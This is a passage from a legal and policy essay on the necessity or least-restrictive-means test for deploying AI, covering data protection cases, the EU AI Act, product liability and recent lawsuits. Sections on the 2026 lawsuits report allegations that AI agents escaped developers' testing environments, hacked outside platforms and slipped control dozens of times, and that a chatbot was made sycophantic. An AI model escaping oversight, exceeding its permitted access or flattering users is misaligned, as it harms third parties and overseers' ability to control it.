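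In practice, the two standards require different amounts of work. To stop the face scan under Article 6(1)(f), a regulator needs to point to only one better option. Data minimisation requires the gym to examine its own choice in detail, including which fields it records and how long it keeps them.

A Romanian case from 2019, *Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA*, shows how the standards work together. The owners of a block of flats had installed cameras in the common areas after burglaries and damage to the lift. An entry system with an intercom and magnetic cards had already failed to prevent them. The Court treated this as evidence that the milder measure was insufficient, but said the owners should still consider whether the cameras could run only at night or blur areas that nobody needed to watch. An AI deployer could likewise first ask whether a simpler system would do and, if not,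 reduce what the AI system collects.

### Registers, badges and fobs

The Swedish school was an early example of a pattern that authorities have since repeated with larger organisations.

In France, the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur planned to test facial recognition at the gates of two secondary schools, in Nice and Marseille, to help staff keep strangers out and to speed up entry. The CNIL examined the plan before the system went live and stated in October 2019 that it was unlawful, because the schools could achieve the same aims with less intrusive means such as badges. In February 2020 the administrative court in Marseille annulled the council's decision to run the trial. The court found that the council had not shown that badge checks, combined if necessary with video surveillance, would not be effective enough. It did not require badges to work as well as face scans,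 which made the alternative much easier to accept. The pupils' consent could not justify the trial either, because they were under the school's authority.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, dealt with a much bigger deployment in February 2024. Serco Leisure and several related trusts had used facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record the working hours of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. Serco argued that sign-in sheets and cards were open to error and abuse. The regulator replied that Serco had produced no evidence of widespread abuse and had not explained why it couldn't discipline people who cheated instead. It did not fine the companies, but ordered them to stop the scans and, within three months, to delete the biometric data they had no legal duty to keep.

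The Serco decision handles equal effectiveness better than the Swedish one. A colleague can borrow a fob but not a fingerprint, so the fob is probably a little worse at preventing fraud. Serco lost because it had not shown that this difference mattered. The regulator also named a second measure, disciplinary action, that would partly make up for the fob's weakness. Such combinations are easy to miss when comparing only one tool with another.

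Between June 2020 and July 2022, the retailer Kmart scanned the face of everyone who entered 28 of its Australian stores, to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. The country's Privacy Commissioner found in August 2025 that this was unlawful because Kmart had less intrusive ways to deal with refund fraud, the system was of limited use, and it collected the biometric data of many thousands of customers whom nobody suspected of anything. The determination relied on suitability, necessity and balancing together, so Kmart cannot win just by showing that one of the alternatives was weak. A tribunal is reviewing the determination and will hold hearings in early 2027, according to the Commissioner's office, the OAIC. The same tribunal upheld only parts of an earlier determination against the hardware chain Bunnings.

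#### A similar case with a different reason

In 2026, Austria's data protection authority decided a case that looks like another example, but on grounds other than necessity. Police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and compared his face with a database of more than 600,000 others. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities later dropped. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* describes the outcome from the perspective of the group that filed the complaint.

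By that account, the authority found that the police had no valid legal basis. They had relied on a general provision about comparing identification data, which the legislature had written for fingerprint records and which did not mention facial recognition. The law also lacked the safeguards that EU rules require for biometric data, and the police could not make up for this with internal measures. The finding did not depend on whether officers could have identified the man in a less intrusive way.

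This follows the order the EDPS recommends, in which a measure without a proper legal basis fails before its necessity is assessed. But it makes the decision a weak precedent for arguing that a measure is unnecessary because a less intrusive one would work. Austria's parliament could respond by passing a clearer law with safeguards, and the police could then use the same software. If the authority had found that a less intrusive method worked just as well, a new law would not have been enough.

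### Necessity for AI models

In all of these cases, the less intrusive alternative was a familiar object or routine. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, tried to apply the same test to AI models themselves. Its Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) covers developers and deployers that rely on legitimate interests.

The organisation must first name an interest that is lawful, precise and real. Building a conversational assistant can qualify, and so can detecting fraud. The necessity step then has two parts: whether the use of personal data will serve the purpose, and whether a less intrusive way exists. The Board draws several consequences for AI:

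- A developer has to justify the amount of personal data by comparing it with less intrusive alternatives that are reasonably available and would work "just as effectively".
- If a model that involves no personal data would also achieve the purpose, using personal data is unnecessary.
- Technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a developer pass, even if they do not make the data fully anonymous.
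- The range of alternatives may depend on whether the organisation has a direct relationship with the people concerned.

A company with a direct relationship to its users can ask them for consent, as the Dutch tennis association could have asked its members, but one that collects text from all over the internet has no practical way to ask the people who wrote it. The second company therefore has fewer alternatives and may, perversely, pass the necessity step more easily, although its practice intrudes on far more people. The Board partly addresses this at the balancing stage, where it warns that indiscriminate collection can have a significant impact.

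The phrase "just as effectively" creates a bigger difficulty. A developer might train an assistant on ten million forum posts, with the authors' names removed, when it could have used one million. The larger dataset will probably make the assistant slightly better at something. If an alternative must match the chosen option exactly, the developer can rule out almost any smaller dataset by pointing to a small loss of quality.

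In a footnote, the Board quotes a much looser standard from an Advocate General's 2008 opinion on Germany's central register of foreign residents. Under that standard, an alternative does not have to be the most effective system, and "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately", so one million posts might well be enough. The Board does not explain how the footnote fits with the main text. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* concludes that the Board sets a high bar for necessity and may have left some ambiguity on purpose. The bar is high only if authorities test developers' claims about quality, because an authority that takes those claims on trust will find that nearly every dataset was necessary.

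#### A proposed change to the law

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to state that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The European Commission proposed a new article to this effect as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states had explicitly opposed the article in their draft. But on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, they agreed a common position, which includes the article, now numbered 88bis.

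This is not yet law. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). KIberblick adds that many AI companies already rely on legitimate interests, so the proposed article would confirm a practice whose legality has been disputed.

*AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, argues that the text would make a far more drastic change, letting companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" because the law would assume that their interest overrides people's rights. It adds that the supposed safeguards, such as the right to object, would apply anyway.

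noyb's criticism mainly concerns the first and last steps of the analysis, where an authority asks whether the interest is legitimate and whether it outweighs people's rights. Article 88bis, as KIberblick describes it, refers back to Article 6(1)(f), and that provision contains the necessity requirement. Data minimisation is in a different article again. A regulator could therefore accept that training an assistant is a legitimate interest and still object that the developer used ten times more data than it needed. Whether authorities would press the point after such a clear political signal is another matter. Until the negotiations end, the Board's opinion describes the current test.

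### When the alternative is another model

A badge is a good alternative to compare with a face scanner, mainly for practical rather than legal reasons. Badges are familiar, and many organisations already use them. A badge also needs no biometric data, so nobody has to measure how much less intrusive it is.

A less intrusive AI model may also make more mistakes. Suppose a hospital wants software to summarise patients' letters. A large model on an outside company's servers leaves out something important in 2 letters out of 100. A smaller model on the hospital's own computers keeps the letters inside the hospital, but leaves out something important in 3 out of 100. These figures are invented, but the choice is realistic. Somebody has to decide whether the smaller model still counts as equally effective, and the answer may change when either model is updated.

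Novovic distinguishes between removing one superfluous field from an otherwise unchanged system, as the Court did in *Mousse*, and replacing the entire system. Replacement is a much bigger step, because the new system may be better at some tasks and worse at others. He accuses the Board of ignoring this in its recommendations on online shops that force customers to open an account. The Board suggests email for tracking orders and telephone calls for changing them, but does not consider whether they work as well as an account. By the same reasoning, he argues, a regulator could object to customer support chatbots because call centres exist.

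The criticism of the Board's reasoning looks fair, but Novovic's remedy would create another problem. A chatbot answers at any hour and never keeps anyone on hold, so a call centre will always be worse in some respect. If any shortfall disqualifies an alternative, the company with the most ambitious product will always pass the test.

Authorities can partly answer this by requiring the organisation to show that it complies. This is the GDPR's accountability principle, and the Board repeats it for AI, saying that authorities should check that organisations have carefully assessed and documented each step. The hospital would have to produce its own comparison of the two models, just as Serco would have had to produce evidence of cheating. The regulator would then have something to examine, and a company could not win merely by asserting that its model is better. But the principle doesn't specify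 how many extra mistakes are acceptable in exchange for keeping the letters in the building.

### Review that comes after deployment

Most of these decisions came long after the systems were in use. Serco's employees had been scanning their faces and fingers for years before the regulator stepped in. Kmart had switched off its system three years before the determination. The Austrian police had used face matching since 2020. In *Schecke*, the Court refused to let anyone challenge the lists that governments had already published.

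Late review does less damage when the remedy is simple. Serco could delete its templates and hand out fobs. A developer that has trained a model on too much personal data cannot easily remove that data, and by the time of the review customers may depend on the product. Both problems make it harder for an authority to insist on the alternative the developer should have chosen at the start.

The directive that preceded the GDPR generally treated checks after the event as sufficient, as the CJEU noted in *Schecke*, and allowed prior checks only for a very limited number of risky uses. The GDPR now requires an impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to pose a high risk, and the organisation must consult the authority if it cannot reduce that risk. The Swedish authority found that the school board had breached both requirements. The European Data Protection Board also says that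 organisations should assess legitimate interests at the outset.

The French case shows that the system can work as intended. The regional council sent its impact assessment to the CNIL, which objected before the cameras were used on any pupils. But the council chose to consult the CNIL, and a company that judges its own risk to be low does not have to. Australia's regulator, the OAIC, has tried to act earlier by publishing guidance for shops that are considering facial recognition. It says that Australian law requires "a precautionary approach" to deploying the technology, although each retailer still makes its own assessment first.

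### Dangers that have nothing to do with data

Data protection law applies to the use of personal data, and "less intrusive" means less intrusive for the people whose data is used. This comparison leaves out other dangers that a capable AI system can pose. For example, a model that finds security holes in source code may use hardly any personal data, but it could help criminals shut down a hospital.

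The Board's opinion discusses such risks only at the balancing step. It mentions that people may use a model with malicious intent and endanger others' safety, and it lists deepfakes, phishing and manipulative AI agents among the harmful practices that developers should try to prevent. At the necessity step, the Board compares options by how they treat personal data. A developer that could have prevented most misuse through restricted release therefore does not have to explain at that point why it chose a wider one. It only has to show, at the balancing step, that the remaining risks do not outweigh its interest. The Board also focuses on people whose data went into training and people whose data the model processes in use, which may not include someone who loses money to an AI-written scam.

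The data protection test sometimes favors a less safe option. Option A was the safest choice in the Utah prescription pilot, but a full medical record contains far more personal data than a list of dispensed medicines. A regulator who looked only for the least intrusive use of data would prefer the list, and the chatbot would go on renewing prescriptions without seeing the laboratory results. The regulator could take account of the patient's interest in not getting the wrong drug, but only by defining the purpose as *safe* renewal, because the list would then no longer be as effective as the full record.

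## Who has to pass the test when an AI system is deployed

Data protection law requires public and private organisations to justify their use of personal data in much the same way. For the other harms an AI system can do, whether a deployment must be justified depends mainly on who deploys it. A European police force must be able to explain why it needs the system, while a company that sells a chatbot usually has to give such an explanation only if someone is hurt and sues.

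### Public bodies under human rights law

Public bodies must meet the proportionality test whether they act through software or officers. The European Court of Human Rights applied the test to facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. Police identified him from pictures on the internet, apparently with facial recognition, and a Russian court fined him for not announcing a demonstration. The European Court found a violation of his rights. It held that using such an intrusive technology met no "pressing social need", because the offence was minor and had endangered nobody.

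That judgment came almost four years after the arrest. *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI* (Murray, 2020) turns the Strasbourg case law into two questions that a public body can answer before it deploys an AI system.

To explain why the deployment is required, the body has to name a concrete objective and show why it matters. It also has to state how long it will use the system, who will see the results, and what evidence puts a person on a watchlist. It should do all this in writing and start again if the objective changes, which makes it harder to repurpose a system bought for something else.

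The body has to consider whether a less invasive method would achieve the same objective or a "sufficiently similar" one. This standard is easier for an alternative to meet than one requiring equal effectiveness.

Murray applies the second question to live facial recognition at a border, where police want to find members of banned terrorist organisations. Officers already check every traveller's papers against a database and can watch for suspicious travel patterns. But a trained member of such a group may carry false papers and stay calm under questioning, and a face match could still identify them. Whether the cameras are necessary then depends on how much they add to the existing checks, which is little if the police have no good photographs of the suspects or usually track them by their aliases.

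In another of Murray's examples, police want to scan a city street for people with outstanding arrest warrants. They could instead visit those people's homes or interview their relatives. Comparing scanning with these ordinary methods requires figures on how often the ordinary methods succeed, how long they take, what crimes the wanted people commit in the meantime, and how likely those people are to walk past a camera.

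Murray also proposes that savings should count in AI's favour when it continues something the state already does, such as comparing a traveller with a passport photograph. If AI is a "step-change" that no realistic increase in staff could have produced, such as following everyone's movements across a city, savings should arguably not count, because there is no earlier service with which to compare the cost. This rule is useful but hard to apply, because face checks that each continue an old practice may amount to tracking a population when a million are made every day. A public body could reach the step-change through a series of modest extensions and claim the savings on each.

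Murray's questions are a proposal, and courts sometimes decide cases without considering less restrictive alternatives. When the article appeared, an appeal was pending over South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the police, largely because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It rejected the argument that the interference was disproportionate. Like the Austrian authority's decision on the climate protester, the ruling allowed the police to try again under better rules.

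### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers private and public organisations. It regulates deployers as well as developers, whom it calls "providers". It uses the word "necessary" in several places but contains no general duty to show that a deployment is necessary.

The EU AI Act uses the word "necessary" most strictly for live facial recognition and similar systems that police use in public places. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans these systems unless their use is "strictly necessary" for one of a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance and check that its duration, area and targets are no wider than they need to be. The police must also consider the harm that would follow if they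 did not use the system. This compares the system with an option without AI, but only crudely, because Article 5 does not specify whether that option is doing nothing or, for example, sending twenty detectives.

The rules on data require a search for alternatives much more clearly. Developers sometimes want to use sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity, to check whether a system is biased. Under Article 10 of the original Act, they could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, on the same conditions. The Act has no equivalent necessity test for the decision to use AI at all.

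Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers a good part of the necessity question in a least restrictive means test. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and to make sure that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer therefore has to compare versions of its own product, but Article 9 doesn't require anyone to compare the software with a recruiter who reads the applications.

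The deployer might seem the right party to make that comparison, and Article 27 does require some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. As adopted in 2024, the article lists six things to describe:

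- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- who is likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The list does not include alternatives. A city could complete the assessment for a system that flags benefit fraud without considering whether more caseworkers would do the job better. The GDPR's impact assessment must cover the necessity and proportionality of using the data, so the city would have to justify its need for people's bank records, but not for the system that reads them. Adding alternatives as a seventh item would fix this with little extra work, at least for a procedural version of the test.

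#### After the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its main effect is to give high-risk systems more time, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most duties for those systems, including those in Articles 9 and 27, were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Until then, a deployer in the EU can skip the fundamental rights assessment without breaching the Act.

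The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the things that can make a system high-risk. A component whose only function is convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts.

The Omnibus is stricter in one area. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the Act has, since 2 December 2026, prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The two prohibitions apply to systems built for that purpose, and to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list possible measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and restrictions on use. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the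 art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or reduce it enough.

This works much like a substantive necessity test with a built-in benchmark. A developer that could have installed the filters its competitors use, but chose not to, may not put the system on the market. The developer does not have to show that another image generator is needed.

The Act also has a gap before release, because it still exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This matters because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the EU's AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, and that lawyers dispute whether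 the Act covers those events.

### Softer rules for governments

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Strasbourg court, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, states need only "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. States must have measures to identify, prevent and mitigate risks, and must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty does not require any particular deployer to look for a less harmful option.

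UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) goes further than either European text, but it is not binding. Under its principle of proportionality, no process in the life of an AI system may exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim, and "the choice to use AI systems and which AI method to use" should be justified. The recommendation addresses companies as well as states.

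The White House budget office regulates US federal agencies' use of AI through memoranda. Memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, required an impact assessment for any AI that affected people's rights or safety. An agency had to support the expected benefit with measurable results. If it could not measure the benefit, it was supposed to show that AI was better suited to the task than alternative strategies. It also had to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, and was not to use the AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.

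M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, it still requires an impact assessment, testing before deployment, human oversight and a way to appeal, but it drops the general right to opt out in favour of a human. That right mattered for judging necessity because it forced an agency to keep the human alternative running, where anyone could compare it with the AI. Neither memorandum amounts to a least restrictive means test, because an agency can show that AI suits a task better than clerks do without showing that it does less harm.

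Canada's federal government comes closer by requiring departments to complete and publish a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision. Departments must say whether they considered a non-automated process and, if so, why they preferred automation. This is the lightest form of the procedural version, since a department can answer in two lines.

### Private companies and safer designs

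Private developers and deployers mostly do not have to justify a deployment in advance. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should identify and prevent harm to people, but the principles are not law. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord under which companies are to commission outside safety checks. The accord sets no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

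Product liability, the law under which injured people sue manufacturers, is the closest thing to a necessity test for American companies. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of the law that many state courts follow, treats a design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe. The court considers what the alternative would have cost and whether it would have made the product less useful. Suppose a patient has a stroke after an automated service renews the wrong drug. The patient's lawyer would point to a version of the service in which a physician approves each renewal, and the company would reply that approval is slow and rarely catches anything serious.

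Three features separate this rule from the necessity test. First, a court applies it only after an injury. Second, the injured person usually has to prove that a better design existed, although in California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Third, courts compare products of the same general kind. A person hurt by a motorcycle usually cannot win by arguing that the maker should have sold cars, so a person hurt by a chatbot would struggle to argue that the company should have offered a telephone line.

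Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A safer design can be evidence of that standard, but the claimant does not have to present one.

#### The chatbot cases

American courts long doubted whether software was a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to fictional characters. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies settled in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the proposed alternatives were reasonable.

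The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted song lyrics automatically, and argue that it could therefore also have ended conversations in which their son discussed suicide. The same kind of argument won the American prisoner's beard case, but it is weaker here because song lyrics are much easier to recognise than a suicidal teenager, and ending the conversation could itself do harm.

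Later complaints extend the theory to adults. In Brooks's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), a man from Ontario says that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT addictive and sycophantic and gave users no warning. He calls the results "avoidable, design-based harms" and seeks damages and an order for reasonable safeguards. Redmond's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (2026) reports similar allegations made in March 2026 by a 49-year-old woman from Pennsylvania. Sycophancy is a promising target for such claims because a developer can make a chatbot less flattering without taking away what most people use it for. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a less flattering version would have prevented their illness.

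### Asking a court to stop the next model

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the lead plaintiff, Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's testing environment and hacked an outside platform. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of what they are building, and alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm.

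By Bot Mutiny's account, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The statute has no necessity step. One test California courts use for unfairness weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, which resembles balancing. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health or comfort. Both theories are arguable. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let environmental groups proceed with part of a case that combined nuisance and unfair competition claims over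 plastic waste.

The difficulty is the order the nonprofits want, which would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable systems. It would prohibit a more capable model even if that model were much safer. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control failures persuasive but the case for this remedy much harder to make. He points out that nobody can completely predict how aircraft and medicines will behave either, but people use them because others can test and monitor them.

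Other plaintiffs have asked for less than a halt to frontier AI development. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. Florida's request is the mildest of the three and deals directly with the lack of supervision. The states' condition could amount to a ban, since no developer can guarantee a model's values. A judge applying a necessity test would ask why Florida's order was not enough before granting either of the others.

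The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the same statute against OpenAI but concentrates on how the company ran its tests. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections it builds into its public models, then tested the unprotected versions in an environment with known weaknesses and too little monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is close to an argument from necessity, since OpenAI may well have needed to test a model without safeguards to learn what it could do, but had little need to do so in an insecure environment.

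OpenAI said after Florida's filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Pausing together with competitors is legally riskier than pausing alone. In September 2026, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down and that this made subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). If such agreements are illegal, a developer can truthfully say that coordinated restraint is not an available alternative unless a government arranges it.

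### The test as a limit on regulators

Companies can also use the least restrictive means test to challenge the rules that restrict them. In the EU, a regulator with a choice of several appropriate measures must use the least onerous one. The Court of Justice stated this in 1990 when it upheld a ban on giving hormones to farm animals, but added that it would strike down such a policy only if it was manifestly inappropriate. Lawmakers still prepare for such challenges. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union defends its new prohibitions as "closely tailored" and points out that developers of general image generators need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

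The US attempt to ban asbestos shows what can happen without that deference. A 1976 statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to control dangerous chemicals by the "least burdensome" adequate means. After ten years of work, the agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had compared it with doing nothing and had not properly assessed the options in between. Congress removed the phrase from the statute in 2016. Asbestos was well studied, and its death toll was known. Nobody has measured the dangers of a new AI model, so a regulator that had to rule out every milder rule for one would probably never finish.

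AI laws that restrict speech can face an even harder test in the United States. In 2024, California banned distributing deceptive AI-made election material, and a man who had published a parody of a presidential candidate's campaign video challenged the law. A federal judge suspended most of it within weeks and struck it down in 2025. The judge applied strict scrutiny and thought the state had the less restrictive option of letting people answer false videos with more speech. That may work for an obvious parody but seems much less likely to work for a convincing fake published the night before an election.

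Developers want the same protection for what chatbots write. In the Character Technologies case, the judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot characters' output as speech at that early stage. If higher courts decide it is speech, a state that orders a chatbot to refuse certain requests may have to prove that no less restrictive rule would work. The developer would still not have to prove anything about the chatbot.

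### Should private deployers have to justify themselves?

The resulting law is lopsided. A welfare office may have to explain why it needs an AI system, while a company exposing far more people to greater danger can wait to be sued. The argument for extending the duty to private deployers runs as follows:

1. A person who exposes others to a significant risk owes them a justification.
2. "It helps me achieve my aim" does not justify a risk if the same aim was achievable with significantly less risk.
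3. Some private AI deployments expose people to significant risks, including people who never agreed to them.
4. Lawsuits after the event do not reliably prevent those risks.
5. Private deployers of such systems should therefore have to look for lower-risk alternatives before deployment, and adopt one that serves the aim well enough and does significantly less harm.

Defenders of economic freedom will reject the first premise. They hold that a liberal state has to justify its restrictions. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg called this a presumption in favour of liberty. Citizens don't have to justify their actions, so someone who opens a bakery doesn't have to prove that the town needs one. On this view, making companies pass the proportionality test reverses the burden of justification, which should fall on the government.

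The objection is right about the bakery, but the presumption is strongest where an action affects only the person acting or people who have agreed to it. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. The right cannot be absolute, since even driving to work puts strangers in some danger. Hansson thinks others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the exposed person. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them get to travel. The platform that OpenAI's agents attacked did not benefit comparably from that test.

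Driving also suggests a better version of the objection. A driver has to drive carefully but doesn't have to show that the journey was necessary. Similarly, a company could accept a duty of care in how it deploys AI and still refuse to explain why it deploys AI. That limit on the duty is fair, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because the necessity test takes the aim as given, for companies as for legislatures, and concerns only the means. Doctronic need not defend its wish to renew prescriptions at a profit, but it would have to explain why it does so without a physician's approval. An option without AI is also one of the means, so the company could not exclude it merely by saying that AI is its business.

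The second premise already includes Goldberg's threshold of a significant difference. The third premise is strongest for bystanders, such as a hospital whose computers are attacked with a released model, because they have not accepted any of the risk. A patient who chooses an AI renewal after an honest explanation has accepted part of it. The California Attorney General says the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

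Companies will dispute the fourth premise, since the threat of damages already gives them a reason to choose safer designs. That threat may be enough for ordinary injuries with an identifiable cause. It fails where victims cannot trace the harm to a particular model, or where the damage would exceed anything the company could pay, because the company then has too little financial reason to prevent it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

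A written search for less restrictive alternatives would take a large developer a few weeks, but it could keep a small clinic from adopting a useful tool at all, depriving its patients of the benefit. This is a good reason to limit the requirement to systems that can seriously injure people or harm large numbers of them, but it isn't a reason to exempt companies because they are private.

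## Stating the aim of the deployment

The least restrictive means test compares different ways of achieving an aim, so someone has to state the aim first. Judges rarely reject an aim as illegitimate, but its wording still matters because an alternative counts only if it achieves the aim. A narrower aim therefore leaves fewer alternatives, and a company can word its aim so narrowly that the deployment passes the necessity test before anyone has looked for an alternative.

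### One service under three aims

Doctronic could describe the aim of its fully automated prescription renewals in at least three ways:

- Patients take their medicine as prescribed. Many things could help with this. Doctors could write longer prescriptions, pharmacists could renew the simple ones, or Doctronic could keep a physician's approval for every renewal.
- Patients without a doctor can renew a prescription within ten minutes, at any hour. Longer prescriptions no longer count, because they do nothing for someone who runs out on a Sunday night. Physician approval still counts if Doctronic can find enough physicians to work nights.
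- An AI renews prescriptions without a physician. Only full automation can do this.

The software and the danger to patients are the same in all three cases. Doctronic would have to explain why it rejected several safer options if the aim were stated most broadly, but it would have nothing to explain if the aim named the technology.

However, the broadest aim is not always the fairest. No single service can make everyone take their medicine, so any service will seem ineffective when a reviewer judges it against that aim. The reviewer could also suggest alternatives that have little to do with the company, such as opening more clinics. The outcome of a dispute about face matching in Australian hardware stores depended largely on whether the aim was defined broadly or narrowly.

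### The Bunnings case

Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, began a two-month trial of face matching in one store in November 2018. According to Pointon Partners' *To scan or not to scan*, Bunnings then extended the system to 62 stores in New South Wales and Victoria that it considered high-risk, and ran it until November 2021.

Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, probably hundreds of thousands of people. Software turned each face into a set of numbers and compared it with a database of a few hundred people whom Bunnings had listed for actual or suspected violent or criminal conduct. The pictures in the database came from Bunnings' own cameras and the state police, according to *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. If the software found a match, it alerted a small group of employees,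 who could watch the person, ask them to leave or call the police. Otherwise, it deleted the data after 4.17 milliseconds on average.

Australia's Privacy Act normally requires consent before an organisation collects biometric data. Bunnings had not obtained consent and relied mainly on an exception for unlawful activity. That exception requires the organisation to have reason to suspect unlawful activity related to its business, and to reasonably believe that collecting the data is necessary to take "appropriate action in relation to the matter". The dispute was about what "the matter" was, since nobody denied that people were stealing from the stores and threatening staff.

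#### All retail crime or known offenders

Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind, who ruled against Bunnings in 2024, took the problem to be retail crime in general, including crime by first-time offenders. She explained in *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision* that a system designed to spot repeat offenders was relevant "only to a small portion of the security threats" the retailer faced. She also found that Bunnings had less intrusive ways to prevent crime, and called face matching "the most intrusive option" in the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians’ privacy with facial recognition tool*. If the aim is to reduce all retail crime, guards and staff training compare well with face matching, because they also work against thieves nobody has caught before.

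Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered it afresh and ruled in February 2026. The Tribunal accepted the company's narrower description of the problem as repeat offending by known offenders. Far fewer alternatives could address that problem. An ordinary camera records a face without recognising it, and a guard can hardly memorise several hundred faces. The OAIC's guide for businesses, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), quotes the Tribunal's finding that no other security control could identify repeat offenders "in the way that FRT did".

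The Tribunal relied on security experts and on the unusual layout of the stores. The stores are large, sell axes and drills, and have several entrances, and customers can drive into them.

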